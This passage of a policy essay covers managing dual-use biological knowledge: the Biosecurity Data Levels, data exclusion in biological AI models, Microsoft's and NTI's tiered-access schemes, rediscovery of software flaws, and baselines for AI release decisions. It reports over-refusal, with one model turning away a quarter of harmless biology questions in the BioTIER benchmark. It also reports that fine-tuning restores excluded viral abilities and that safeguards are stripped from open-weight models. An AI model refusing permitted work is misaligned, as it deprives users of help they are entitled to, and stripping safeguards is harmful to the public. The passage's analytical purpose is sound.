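Weighing every disclosure separately takes time and expert help that many laboratories lack. Supporters of a narrow tier want experts to decide in advance which few kinds of knowledge need strict control, so that researchers can publish the rest without special review. They believe a small part of biology carries most of the catastrophic risk.

Restricting a few datasets can prevent much of the risk if those few account for most of it. Suppose researchers produce 1,000 new datasets in a year, and ten of them account for 90 per cent of the catastrophic risk they add. Controls that prevent 90 per cent of the misuse of those ten would remove 81 per cent of the added risk and leave the other 990 datasets open. If every dataset added the same risk, the same controls on ten of them would remove less than 1 per cent.

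The evidence that the risk is concentrated in a narrow tier is mostly expert judgement. According to *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, most AI models for biology pose no substantial risk, and reviewing them all would delay useful work. Lewis and colleagues, however, doubt that anyone can clearly separate the dangerous knowledge from the rest.

### The five Biosecurity Data Levels

In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (*Science*, February 2026), Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues give a detailed proposal for a narrow tier. They would sort data about pathogens into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), according to how much the data could help an AI model acquire dangerous abilities, such as predicting which variants of a virus would spread more easily. They also suggest controls for each level.

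| Level | What the data could teach an AI model | Condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing listed below; this level covers most biological data | None |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells | Managed access |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics reach new species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Accredited identity |
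| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect people spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and treatment | Approval for the intended use |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of possible pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural strains | Screening in advance |

The names imitate laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales are otherwise unrelated. The upper levels mainly cover data linking a virus's genes to its behaviour. Bloomfield and colleagues think such data matter most because cells and organisms are so complex that a genetic sequence alone reveals little about how a virus will behave.

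Each level keeps the controls of the one below it and adds more. At BDL-1, data holders would record who uses the data and why, limit how much each person can download, and watch for unusual activity. BDL-2 would add stronger proof of identity and hidden markers that let officials trace a leak, though these are still technically difficult to maintain.

At BDL-3 and BDL-4, researchers would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that holds the data. They would run their own programs there and take out only results that had passed a check. A model trained on the most hazardous data would have to stay inside.

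This arrangement would meet an objection that Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory raised at the 2025 National Academies workshop. Brase thought tiered access would be hard to enforce because "once anybody gets access to it, it's out of your control". A user who never receives a copy of the data cannot pass one on. Researchers in England already study health records this way, but existing systems do not handle large-scale AI training, and adding that capacity would be expensive.

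The restricted category is broader than it first appears, because BDL-1 includes genetic sequences from viruses that infect any animal or plant, a large share of virology. The controls at that level are light, but they would still affect many people who study crop diseases or livestock. The claim that only a small fraction of data needs restricting fits BDL-3 and BDL-4 much better.

### Why the levels cover only new data

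Bloomfield and colleagues would apply the levels to newly created data, not to existing public data. Restricting data already on the open web would do little to limit what an attacker can obtain. Restricting a new dataset can reduce marginal risk more, because attackers may have no other way to get it.

New data are also hard to produce. Many people can rent computers and download the code for a biological AI model, but measuring how changes in a virus affect its behaviour takes a laboratory, money and skill. Someone who cannot do those experiments has to rely on other people's results.

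The researcher would propose a level before collecting any data, and a committee would review that choice by a fixed deadline. This could prevent a repeat of the H5N1 dispute, which began over finished papers.

### Training without viral data

The data levels would achieve little if AI models could acquire the same abilities without the restricted data. Developers have partly tested this by leaving viruses out of their training data. ESM3, the protein model that Nick Sofroniew discussed at the National Academies workshop, did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses after EvolutionaryScale excluded viral proteins. That result supports the theory behind the data levels, but it also makes the model less useful to virologists, as Sofroniew described.

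Evo 2, a model trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life, gave a similar result. Its developers left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data. *The time window before biological AI spreads* reports that this made the model worse at making predictions about human viruses.

Excluding data from a model's training may not have a lasting effect once other people have the model. Some members of Bloomfield's group trained Evo 2 further on sequences from human viruses, and it became better at predicting human viruses it had not seen. Britain's AI Security Institute tested data exclusion in protein models that anyone can download. Its *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) concludes that the method is effective and selective, but that its effect does not necessarily survive further training.

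These results favour controlling data at the source over relying on each developer to leave them out of its models, because anyone with enough skill can add public data back to a model. Developers can release their models more freely if the data are not public, which Bloomfield and colleagues count as a benefit of their proposal.

The experiments with Evo 2 and ESM3 mostly measured how well a model predicts facts about viruses, which is much easier than creating a dangerous one. They also tested excluding sequences and proteins, not the data on viral behaviour that the upper levels would protect. Some models already predict from a virus's sequence alone how well it will thrive. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would have to revise the levels if AI could learn enough from sequences, because BDL-3 and BDL-4 would then protect data that an attacker no longer needed.

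For now, AI tools for biology seem likely to keep depending on data. The National Academies expect them to continue learning their patterns from large datasets (*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, 2025).

### Which questions a chatbot should refuse

Developers of general chatbots have to draw a similar boundary around what their models will explain. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, test whether models refuse dangerous biology questions and answer harmless ones. The team works at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 questions, which the team divided into three sets:

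- Catastrophe avoidance has 249 questions on the most dangerous material. Marshall and colleagues want developers to remove this material from training data, and models to refuse it to everyone except researchers who test the safeguards.
- Biomedical dual-use research has 149 questions. Models should answer them only for verified scientists whose institutions oversee their work.
- Related biology has 144 questions that models should always answer. Many are harmless questions about risky subjects, which show whether a model can tell the difference.

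The size of each set reflects the design of the test. Marshall and colleagues think only a tiny fraction of all biological knowledge belongs in the catastrophe set.

Between April and July 2026 the team asked each of 52 models every question ten times, without indicating that the user was a verified scientist. The models were therefore supposed to refuse all 398 questions in the first two sets. Refusal rates ranged from 5.6 per cent to 96.4 per cent, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest. No model that users can download and run themselves refused even half.

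Most models answered more than 98 per cent of the harmless questions. The strictest models answered fewer, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3 per cent, refusing about 34 of the 144 on average. It also answered, on average, about 14 of the 398 questions it should have refused. Its unnecessary refusals clustered around risky subjects, so they would seldom have affected a student with an ordinary biology question but might often have affected a biosafety officer.

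A model can refuse more dangerous questions without refusing many more harmless ones. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5 per cent of the dangerous questions in May and 73.5 per cent in July, yet it answered almost as many harmless ones as before. Over the same period, the refusal rate for dangerous questions fell from 67.2 to 52.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and from 80.2 to 68.0 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.20. A refusal score can therefore become outdated within two months, even if the model's name stays the same.

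Only ten of the 398 questions were refused by every model in at least seven of ten attempts. The least strict model usually answered 95 per cent of the 398. One company's caution gives limited protection while another company's comparable model will answer, so Marshall and colleagues want developers to agree on a minimum standard.

The test counts any substantive answer, even a wrong one, so the scores are an upper limit on the information a model reveals. Only trials with people can measure how much that information helps in a laboratory. Marshall and colleagues also apply managed access to their own work by requiring organisations to request the questions.

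### How Microsoft released its protein study

Microsoft researchers found that AI tools for designing proteins could produce altered versions of harmful proteins that slipped past the screening of DNA orders.

Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how the team handled the discovery, which came from a case study it began in late 2023. The team followed the usual practice for serious software flaws. For ten months it worked privately with DNA companies and other partners to investigate the weakness and improve the screening. The team published in *Science* in October 2025, after companies in many countries had adopted the improvements.

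Even after the repairs, the methods and data could have helped someone look for remaining gaps. Microsoft consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts about what to do with this material. Some wanted full publication so that others could reproduce and extend the work, while others urged restraint.

The team published the paper and placed the sensitive material with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit organisation. IBBIS holds it in several tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they intend to do, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to grant access. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality.

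Under the arrangement, IBBIS can also declassify material when the risk subsides. If IBBIS closes, another trusted organisation will take over. An endowment from Microsoft pays the running costs. Microsoft believes this is the first time a leading scientific journal has formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard.

In 2012, the American biosecurity board called for a way to share sensitive details with selected researchers, and Microsoft's arrangement is a small working example. Such an arrangement might also have helped in the toxin dispute, because botulism specialists could have applied to a committee for the sequence instead of depending on the team that discovered the toxin.

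Microsoft had advantages that many biologists would lack. The weakness was in software, the companies that needed the fix were easy to identify, and Microsoft could afford an endowment. A scientist who discovers a weakness in human immunity may have no fix to distribute before publication. The vetting and the tiers could still be useful in that case, but it would be much harder to agree on a date for full release.

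### NTI's framework for biological AI tools

In January 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which also works on biological threats, published a plan for sharing biological AI tools, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026). The plan bases its checks on how dangerous a tool is and whether users receive a copy of it. Carter and Butchello interviewed developers, funders and other experts, and studied six organisations that had used or considered managed access.

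A developer can hand over the complete model, including its code, its training data and the numerical weights it learned in training. Alternatively, the developer can keep the model and let people send it requests through an online interface. The second method allows the developer to watch for suspicious use and prevents users from removing safeguards. Carter and Butchello therefore accept lighter checks for it:

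| Risk level of the tool | Who may receive the full model | Who may use it online |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

A university or company email address would usually be enough to show that a user is identifiable and legitimate. A user who needs to show a reason might also join a video call or provide official identification, along with evidence of scientific work. For a specific project, the developer would check funding documents or contact a colleague who knows about the plans.

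A program that predicts whether two proteins will interact belongs at level 1. A model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens belongs at level 4 if its developers have also tested it against new experimental data. Carter and Butchello would assign a tool a higher level if it works across many organisms or can produce designs unlike anything in nature. They expect fewer tools at levels 3 and 4 than at the lower levels.

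NTI's framework complements the data levels, because a dangerous tool may come from data that are already public. Online access can even bring a tool to more people than publishing its code would, because many scientists lack the computers or expertise to run a complex model themselves.

### A gradual boundary and changing risks

Nobody has found a natural gap between dangerous and harmless biology. Marshall and colleagues describe the threshold as "a gradient, not a solid line", although all their questions went through three rounds of expert review.

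Bloomfield and colleagues hope to reduce disagreements between reviewers by using objective rules based on the virus family, the property an experiment measures and the amount of data. They criticise American policy for asking scientists whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", but their own definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 use the same words. They acknowledge that regulators would have to turn the levels into precise technical rules, so the hardest part of the work remains.

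Mistakes do less harm when there are several levels of restriction. If a committee places a dataset one level too high, researchers face an extra check but can still use it. If the only options were publication and secrecy, the same mistake would shut them out.

Another way to avoid judging content is to vet the people who want it. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue that filters suit biology poorly because nobody can reliably predict what a new biological design will do. They propose three tiers of identity checks, modelled on banks' anti-money-laundering rules. These checks would help with unfamiliar designs, but someone would still have to decide which tools justify the strictest tier.

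Participants in the National Academies workshop warned that any list will also go out of date as technology improves. Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent board to revise the rules regularly, and NTI likewise expects the risk levels in its framework to change.

A board can release restricted data when the danger passes, as the IBBIS arrangement allows, but it cannot recall data that is already public. Some workshop participants therefore suggested starting with narrow access and widening it as experts learn more. This is probably safer for borderline data, but applying it to all data would break the promise to leave most of biology open.

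### Scientists with fewer resources

Tests of legitimacy tend to favour people at rich, established institutions. A virologist at a new laboratory in a poor country may have few publications and a little-known employer, even though the virus is spreading nearby. Several people Carter and Butchello interviewed wanted flexible criteria for this reason. One wanted a person, not an automatic check, to make the decision, and another project participant stressed free or cheap access.

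Running the checks also costs money. A small international organisation that holds sensitive material from a DNA screening study told NTI it expected to spend staff time on every applicant and might have to pay lawyers. Bloomfield and colleagues want the United States Congress to fund a shared research environment that small laboratories could use, with fees covering some of the running costs. Scientists abroad might not trust a system run by the American government. One of NTI's interviewees added that some researchers would hesitate to identify themselves, fearing their interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

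Delays can exclude people too. Committees that control access to human genetic data at the National Institutes of Health sometimes take months to answer a request, and some applicants have found the decisions arbitrary. Bloomfield and colleagues propose guaranteed response times and a right of appeal. These are good remedies for slow or unfair refusals, but they do not help scientists who never apply because the process looks too difficult.

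University promotion practices are another obstacle. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a University of Virginia academic who sits on promotion committees writes that such committees have only recently begun to reward openly released software, and that most would not give similar credit for a tool with restricted access. Universities could change this, but until they do, young researchers who follow NTI's advice may hurt their chances of promotion.

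### Whether controls would have slowed the response to COVID-19

The same academic asks a harder question in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026). Scientists openly shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020, before most governments had begun an emergency response. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus attached to human cells. Moderna and BioNTech were already using such data to choose vaccine candidates when the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March.

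Under the data levels, the genome alone would probably have been BDL-1, with fairly light controls. Many of the studies that followed could have been BDL-3 or BDL-4. Even a modest delay in sharing them might have slowed work on vaccines, tests and forecasts.

The proposers anticipated this objection. Their article in *Science* recommends expert panels that could lift restrictions during an outbreak, and Bloomfield and colleagues would exempt data on any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. But in January 2020 nobody knew how far the virus would spread. A panel would have had to recognise the emergency before the evidence was clear, and perhaps before its first meeting.

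Current practice gives some idea of how long the delay could be. Biohub, which provides AI models for biology, lets scientists apply to work with restricted keywords or sequences, but warns in its *Request for Research Access* that a review may take up to 30 days. A 30-day review starting on 10 January 2020 would have ended on 9 February.

Automatically exempting any new human disease would avoid the wait, but it would permanently release some of the data the upper levels are meant to protect. It would be safer to approve vaccine makers and public health laboratories before an outbreak, so that they could begin work at once while the restrictions stayed in place for everyone else. This would still exclude useful scientists whom nobody had thought to approve, which is the main worry of people who favour publishing by default.

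The COVID-19 objection is therefore strong against a system that starts vetting people after an outbreak begins, but weaker against one that has already approved many laboratories in many countries. The value of the exemption Bloomfield and colleagues propose depends heavily on how quickly a panel would have to act, which they do not specify.

### Uptake by December 2026

More than 100 researchers supported controls on biological data at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. Bloomfield and colleagues claim only that the researchers endorsed data controls, though Axios reported that they had endorsed the framework itself. The conference is evidence that scientists support the general idea, but much weaker evidence that they agree on the five levels.

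Policy organisations have since taken up the subject. Judd (2026), writing on behalf of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, proposes managed access for American biological data in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*. Judd argues for it on grounds of innovation as well as security, because the country's data are scattered across incompatible systems. *Deterrence by Resilience*, an August Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), also makes recommendations on governing biological data.

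The data levels would not bind anyone without legislation, or at least rules from research funders. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that the system can last only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules, since data released in one country are available in all of them. Even then, a government could train a model on its own secret data.

Voluntary schemes have advanced further. IBBIS shares Microsoft's material with approved researchers, Biohub reviews requests for restricted work, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, has promised a platform for fair access to its AI tools. Jassi Pannu, who helped design the data levels, told Axios that some other developers were excluding viral data on a "best guess" because they had no expert guidance on which data were dangerous.

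## Whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway

Controls on papers and data reduce risk only if attackers could not get the same knowledge some other way. People who say attackers would get it anyway may mean that an attacker could discover it, that other attackers would pass it on, or that another scientist would soon publish it. Shevlane and Dafoe list all three as routes to "counterfactual possession", which means having the knowledge even if it is not published. People often confuse the three, although evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

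During the dispute over GPT-2, two master's students rebuilt the model, which was fair evidence that a malicious group could do the same, at least if it could read OpenAI's paper. But they also put their copy online, which made it available to people who could not have built one. Shevlane and Dafoe add that many groups able to rebuild a model from a paper could not have come up with the paper's ideas.

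### Discovery, sharing and publication by others

If an attacker could make the discovery alone, the paper adds less to that attacker's chance of success. How much less depends on how long the discovery would take. Suppose a weapons group has a 10 per cent chance each year of discovering a method. It will very probably succeed eventually, but its chance of succeeding within five years is only 41 per cent. Publishing the method today would save the group ten years on average.

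When attackers share knowledge, one group's discovery reaches groups that could not have made it. Suppose ten groups each have that 10 per cent yearly chance, and each passes on whatever it finds. After one year, there is a 65 per cent chance that all ten have the method, compared with 10 per cent for each group without sharing. Attackers do trade some kinds of knowledge. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) describes a market in which criminals, companies and governments buy and sell software flaws. A group planning a global catastrophe probably has less reason to sell, because any buyer could expose it.

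Once another scientist publishes the same finding, the original paper adds almost no further risk, because everyone can already read the finding, including attackers who could neither discover it nor buy it. The paper adds its full risk until then, so it matters how long that takes. In the earlier 30-year example, each year of delay lowered the risk even though the design eventually became public. Delay helps most when defenders are already working on a countermeasure that they can finish before the delay ends.

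### The whole-field rule

Researchers can do little about what attackers discover themselves, but they can influence what other scientists publish. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore treat the two differently. They think researchers should ignore the possibility that others will publish the same knowledge, along with the related argument that a paper adds only a little to the existing literature. Instead, they think researchers should ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

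Suppose five teams independently find a dangerous method, and each publishes because the others probably will. Each team is right that its own paper makes almost no difference, but together they have released a method that all five might have preferred to withhold.

The usual argument against holding back is that one team's restraint achieves nothing if the others publish. This is correct in a field where nobody holds back, but teams that act on it help to keep the field that way. Suppose five teams could publish the same method and one holds back. If each of the other four has an 80 per cent chance of publishing, independently of the rest, the method stays secret only 0.16 per cent of the time. The team that held back loses the credit for the discovery, and the world is hardly any safer. If scientists in the field have come to expect restraint, and each of the other four has only a 10 per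 cent chance of publishing, the method stays secret about 66 per cent of the time.

Joliot's team of nuclear physicists published its fission results in 1939 partly because it doubted that everyone else would keep quiet. Nearly all American physicists cooperated in withholding sensitive results a year later, once Breit's committee was reviewing their papers.

*Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to similar reasoning among companies that build advanced AI. It calls the reasoning "anti-cooperative" because the companies should be agreeing not to build systems that pose unacceptable risks. It also points out that there are only three to ten such companies, so each one's share of the total risk is a third to a tenth. A tenth of an unacceptable risk of extinction is probably still unacceptable.

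That arithmetic works for accidents, because each company's system could fail separately, but not for a published method, because attackers learn almost nothing from a fifth paper that they couldn't learn from the first four. So the argument that someone else would do it anyway is stronger for knowledge than for many other dangers, provided that someone else would in fact publish it.

The whole-field rule also changes the test from marginal risk, which compares the world with and without one disclosure, to a comparison of two policies. That suits journals, funders and scientific societies, which set policies. For a single researcher, it seems reasonable to consider another team's paper when there is firm evidence that it is coming, such as a finished manuscript, but not to rely on a general feeling that somebody will publish. A researcher who knows the other team can also propose that both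 wait.

Following the rule can mean publishing. For example, most programmers would want everyone in their field to publish software flaws once the maker has had time to fix them.

### The mousepox experiment

Deciding whether a finding was already within reach can be hard. In the Australian study of 2001, for example, the researchers had not expected their altered mousepox virus to kill vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, which killed more people in the twentieth century than all of that century's wars, according to Lewis and colleagues.

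According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*, the scientists thought it better to make the information public than to suppress it. The head of their research agency consulted the Australian government, which had no objection because the work did not violate the treaty against biological weapons. That legal judgement did not settle whether publication would make an attack more likely. Nobody at the journal expected trouble, because it had printed similar papers in 1996 and 1998. Ron Jackson, one of the researchers, later said that four earlier papers had described a comparable effect in a related virus.

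Those papers support the claim that the result was predictable. But it surprised Jackson's team, who worked in the field. A finding can look obvious once somebody has reported it. To test whether it was predictable, a reviewer could describe the experiment to several specialists without telling them the result, and count how many predict the outcome.

If the result was predictable, defenders could have predicted it too. Yet the experts who defended the paper believed that it prompted work on smallpox drugs. Knowledge that specialists could have worked out may therefore have little effect until someone states it plainly. That is a reason to issue a warning, but also to doubt that every attacker had already drawn the same conclusion.

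Another argument for a warning comes from stories, mentioned by Lewis and colleagues, of researchers who threw out their virus stocks after a surprising and possibly dangerous result and never published it. If the stories are true, those researchers kept the hazard from attackers but did not warn the next laboratory to come across it.

Even if the paper added little to the technical literature, many people outside the field learned from news coverage why it mattered. Jackson's colleague Ian Ramshaw mentioned the coming paper, and what it implied for the smallpox vaccine, while talking to *New Scientist* about something else. The magazine prepared an article to appear with the paper, and Jackson believes the article sensationalised the results. Interest revived after someone posted anthrax letters in the United States that October. The Federation of American Scientists reports that some scientists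 complained the research gave terrorists a roadmap for overcoming the vaccine.

The later work on antiviral drugs is a benefit, but it is hard to say how much of it depended on full publication. The anthrax letters probably also increased interest in such drugs. A private warning to governments that stored smallpox vaccine might have been enough to start the work, though it would have reached fewer of the laboratories at risk of repeating the accident.

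### How often people rediscover software flaws

Rediscovery is easier to measure in software, where companies keep records of who reported each flaw and when. Herr and colleagues examined more than 2,600 serious flaws and found that 12.7 per cent had a second, independent discoverer. Earlier studies had reported between 1 and 9 per cent.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied data RAND had obtained on more than 200 methods of attack that exploited flaws unknown to the software's makers. A private group had collected the methods between 2002 and 2016. Ablon and Bogart estimated how many of the flaws other people would find and make public over different lengths of time.

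| Study | Flaws | Share found by someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Herr and colleagues | OpenSSL, an encryption library | 3.4% |
| Herr and colleagues | Chrome browser, 2009–2017 | 10.8% |
| Herr and colleagues | Firefox browser | 14% |
| Herr and colleagues | Android phones, 2016–2017 | 21.9% |
| Ablon and Bogart | Private collection, within 90 days | 0.9% |
| Ablon and Bogart | Private collection, within a year | 5.8% |
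| Ablon and Bogart | Private collection, over 14 years | 40% |

The studies reached different results partly because they covered different people. Herr and colleagues counted reports to software makers, often from people who were searching the same program with similar tools. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private groups look for different flaws and use different techniques. The period matters too. Herr and colleagues could see a second discovery only between the first report and the public announcement, because people have little reason to report a flaw once it is public. For Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

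Discoveries can also cluster. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for three years until two teams found it within a few days of each other. An average rate is a poor guide when several groups have just started looking in the same place.

The methods in the private collection lasted 6.9 years on average before the flaws they relied on became public or stopped being usable. A quarter lasted less than 18 months, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. Someone who disclosed one of these flaws because they expected it to be public within a year anyway would usually have been wrong. Flaws that the group had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average, perhaps because more people already knew about them.

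Neither study measures how often an enemy finds a flaw and keeps quiet. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* raises this point about the RAND figures, because critics of nondisclosure worry most about secret discovery by hostile governments. Herr and colleagues offer limited evidence from a leak of an American intelligence agency's tools, where someone else had already found and used one of five serious flaws. They advise scepticism about the resulting 20 per cent rate, because nobody outside the agency knows how many other flaws it held.

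AI has made the older figures a poor guide to current software. Lang (2026), a developer at the software company Red Hat, reported in April that independent groups using AI were finding the same flaws while the makers were still preparing repairs in private. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Bagnall, 2026) estimates that perhaps a third of the valid security flaws in Samba, a file-sharing program, are now reported more than once. In May 2026, Slashdot reported that Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux kernel, had called flaws found by AI "pretty much by definition not secret". The kernel's documentation describes several researchers finding the same flaw, often on the same day.

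Even so, Bagnall sees a reason to keep coordinating repairs. AI also makes it easier to work out an attack from a repair or an announcement, so it now matters more that everyone installs the repair at the same time. Publishing a flaw can therefore increase the danger even when the flaw is easy to rediscover.

These rates may not carry over to biology. Everyone who searches a program for flaws can work on an identical copy, and a computer can run thousands of tests overnight. A biological experiment may take months and needs a laboratory, materials and trained staff. This suggests that rediscovery is slower in biology, especially for attackers, who also have to hide their work.

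Scientists sometimes reach the same result at about the same time because they are pursuing the same question, as the two H5N1 teams did with different experiments. AI could also speed up rediscovery where most of the research can be done on a computer, such as making predictions from public data. A reviewer would learn more from counting the laboratories close to a particular result and estimating how hard it would be for an attacker to repeat their work than from applying a rediscovery rate from software.

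### How the baseline moves

Reviewers who estimate what attackers could learn anyway must decide which tools to count. If they count every search engine and AI model available on the day of the review, small additions to attackers' knowledge can build up, as in the earlier example of the twenty papers, and each addition can be larger than the last.

Suppose a trained person with books and a search engine has a 1 per cent chance of completing a dangerous task. Each new AI model multiplies that chance by 1.2, and reviewers approve any model that raises it by no more than a quarter over what is already available. Every model passes, and after ten releases the chance is 6.2 per cent. The increase from each model has grown from 0.2 percentage points for the first to about 1 point for the tenth. If the reviewers had compared each model with the original 1 per cent and refused any that more than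 doubled it, they would have stopped the fourth.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could lead to this kind of exponential growth. Papers and models can also raise each other's baselines. Developers train models on published papers, and an editor may then accept a more detailed paper because a chatbot can already explain the subject. The baseline also depends on which chatbot is used, since the least cautious ones answer most of the hazardous biology questions that stricter ones refuse.

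Some AI companies have written comparisons with rivals into their safety policies. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found such comparisons, explicit or implied, in at least six of the 13 policies companies had published by October 2025. OpenAI's policy allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change, to stay more protective than the rival and to act only if the overall risk of severe harm would not meaningfully increase. Anthropic's policy had a similar provision, under which the company would also call for regulation.

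The companies' reasoning resembles the claim that another scientist would publish anyway, and it is sound when users can switch freely to an equally capable model. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can tell when this is true. A company has trouble measuring its own model's abilities, and it knows even less about a rival's model or safeguards. People might combine two models with different strengths to do something neither could help with alone. If one company drops its safeguards, several others could follow at once. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline lower its safety standards because a competitor had caused more deaths.

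### Openly downloadable models

The moving baseline matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. A company can withdraw a model it runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall copies other people hold. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* therefore rejects comparisons with earlier open releases as a basis for approving new ones.

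OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, in August 2025. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), it scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well, so the release added very little to what those models already offered. But the best models had also come within five points of OpenAI's estimate of human experts' performance, and comparing models with one another does not show that shared progress.

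Supporters of open release point to benefits that such comparisons leave out. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that open models at roughly current levels of ability reduce the risk of AI escaping human control, because researchers outside the big companies can study and alter them and the public can see what AI can do. The post accepts that open models could also speed up AI development, which is probably harmful, and that the balance depends on quantities that are hard to estimate.

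Critics respond that safeguards on these models do not last. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that people have posted thousands of versions with the safeguards deliberately removed, and that each developer decides alone whether to release a model, without shared standards. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that the stricter the safety tests a model passes, the more open it can be. The *International AI Safety Report* describes another possibility, which is to separate a model's dangerous abilities from the rest and release only the safe part.

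The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends the strictest checks for open models that surpass the best closed ones. This focuses the checks on the releases that would add the most to what is already available, but the threshold rises whenever closed models improve. An open model released in 2028 could therefore avoid the strictest checks with abilities that would have required them in 2026. According to the framework, most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools, so claims that a release adds little often lack good evidence.

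### Proposals for a fixed baseline

One remedy is to compare every release with the technology available at the same past date. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. Developers' policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use, and the paper recommends that they state it clearly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also distinguishes standards fixed at a particular time from assessments of marginal risk in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). Human performance could also serve as a fixed baseline, but not a company's own previous model, which changes with every release.

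A fixed baseline can also overstate what refusing to release a model would achieve. If dangerous knowledge spreads widely after 2023, a new model that merely repeats it will look dangerous compared with 2023, even though withholding the model would protect almost nobody. The current baseline is the right one for estimating the effect of a single refusal, while the fixed baseline shows how much the chance of success has risen in total. In the invented example, the fourth model raises that chance by a fifth compared with the third, to more than double the original level.

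Reviewers therefore need both figures. When the total risk is too high but refusing any single release would achieve little, they have to look beyond individual releases to rules that bind all developers or to stronger defences. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* similarly urges developers to be ready to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

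Better defences are a good reason to relax a limit based on a past date. If a new treatment makes an old weapon much less deadly, information about that weapon needs less protection. Wider availability of the dangerous information is a much weaker reason, because accepting it would let the limit loosen again as more information spreads.

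## How much written knowledge helps someone build a weapon

An attacker who gets hold of a dangerous method still has to make it work, and many people who study past weapons programmes think this is most of the difficulty. They argue that programmes usually fail for lack of skill, organisation or materials, and rarely for lack of published facts. If so, even attackers who learn something new from a paper may be barely more likely to succeed.

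### The case that skill matters more than facts

Much of the skill needed for weapons work is tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down. For example, someone who has grown cells for years can see when they are unhealthy but may struggle to tell a beginner what to look for.

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied this idea to the bomb in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). American designers told them that calculations alone could not settle whether a design would work, so newcomers needed years beside experienced colleagues to develop good judgement. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if every country stopped designing nuclear weapons for a generation, much of the skill would disappear with the designers, and later builders would have to reinvent it even though they still had the documents.

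The Soviet bomb is weak evidence that building a weapon takes skill that written knowledge doesn't provide. Spies had supplied a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb by 1945, and the Soviet Union did not test its own version until 1949, but it also had to build the reactors that made the plutonium.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes a similar case about biology in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), which compares several state programmes with that of the cult Aum Shinrikyo. She argues that the skill needed belongs to teams more than to individuals, so a programme loses it when people leave or stop talking to one another. Secrecy makes this worse, because dividing the work to prevent leaks also prevents colleagues from solving problems together. When Soviet officials moved production of a biological weapon to a new plant in Kazakhstan, they sent written instructions and experienced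 staff, but the plant still needed several years to make the process work.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo had more resources than most terrorist groups, including thousands of members, a fortune estimated in the hundreds of millions of dollars, its own buildings and several scientists with postgraduate training. For the 2011 report *Aum Shinrikyo*, former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members about the group's weapons work.

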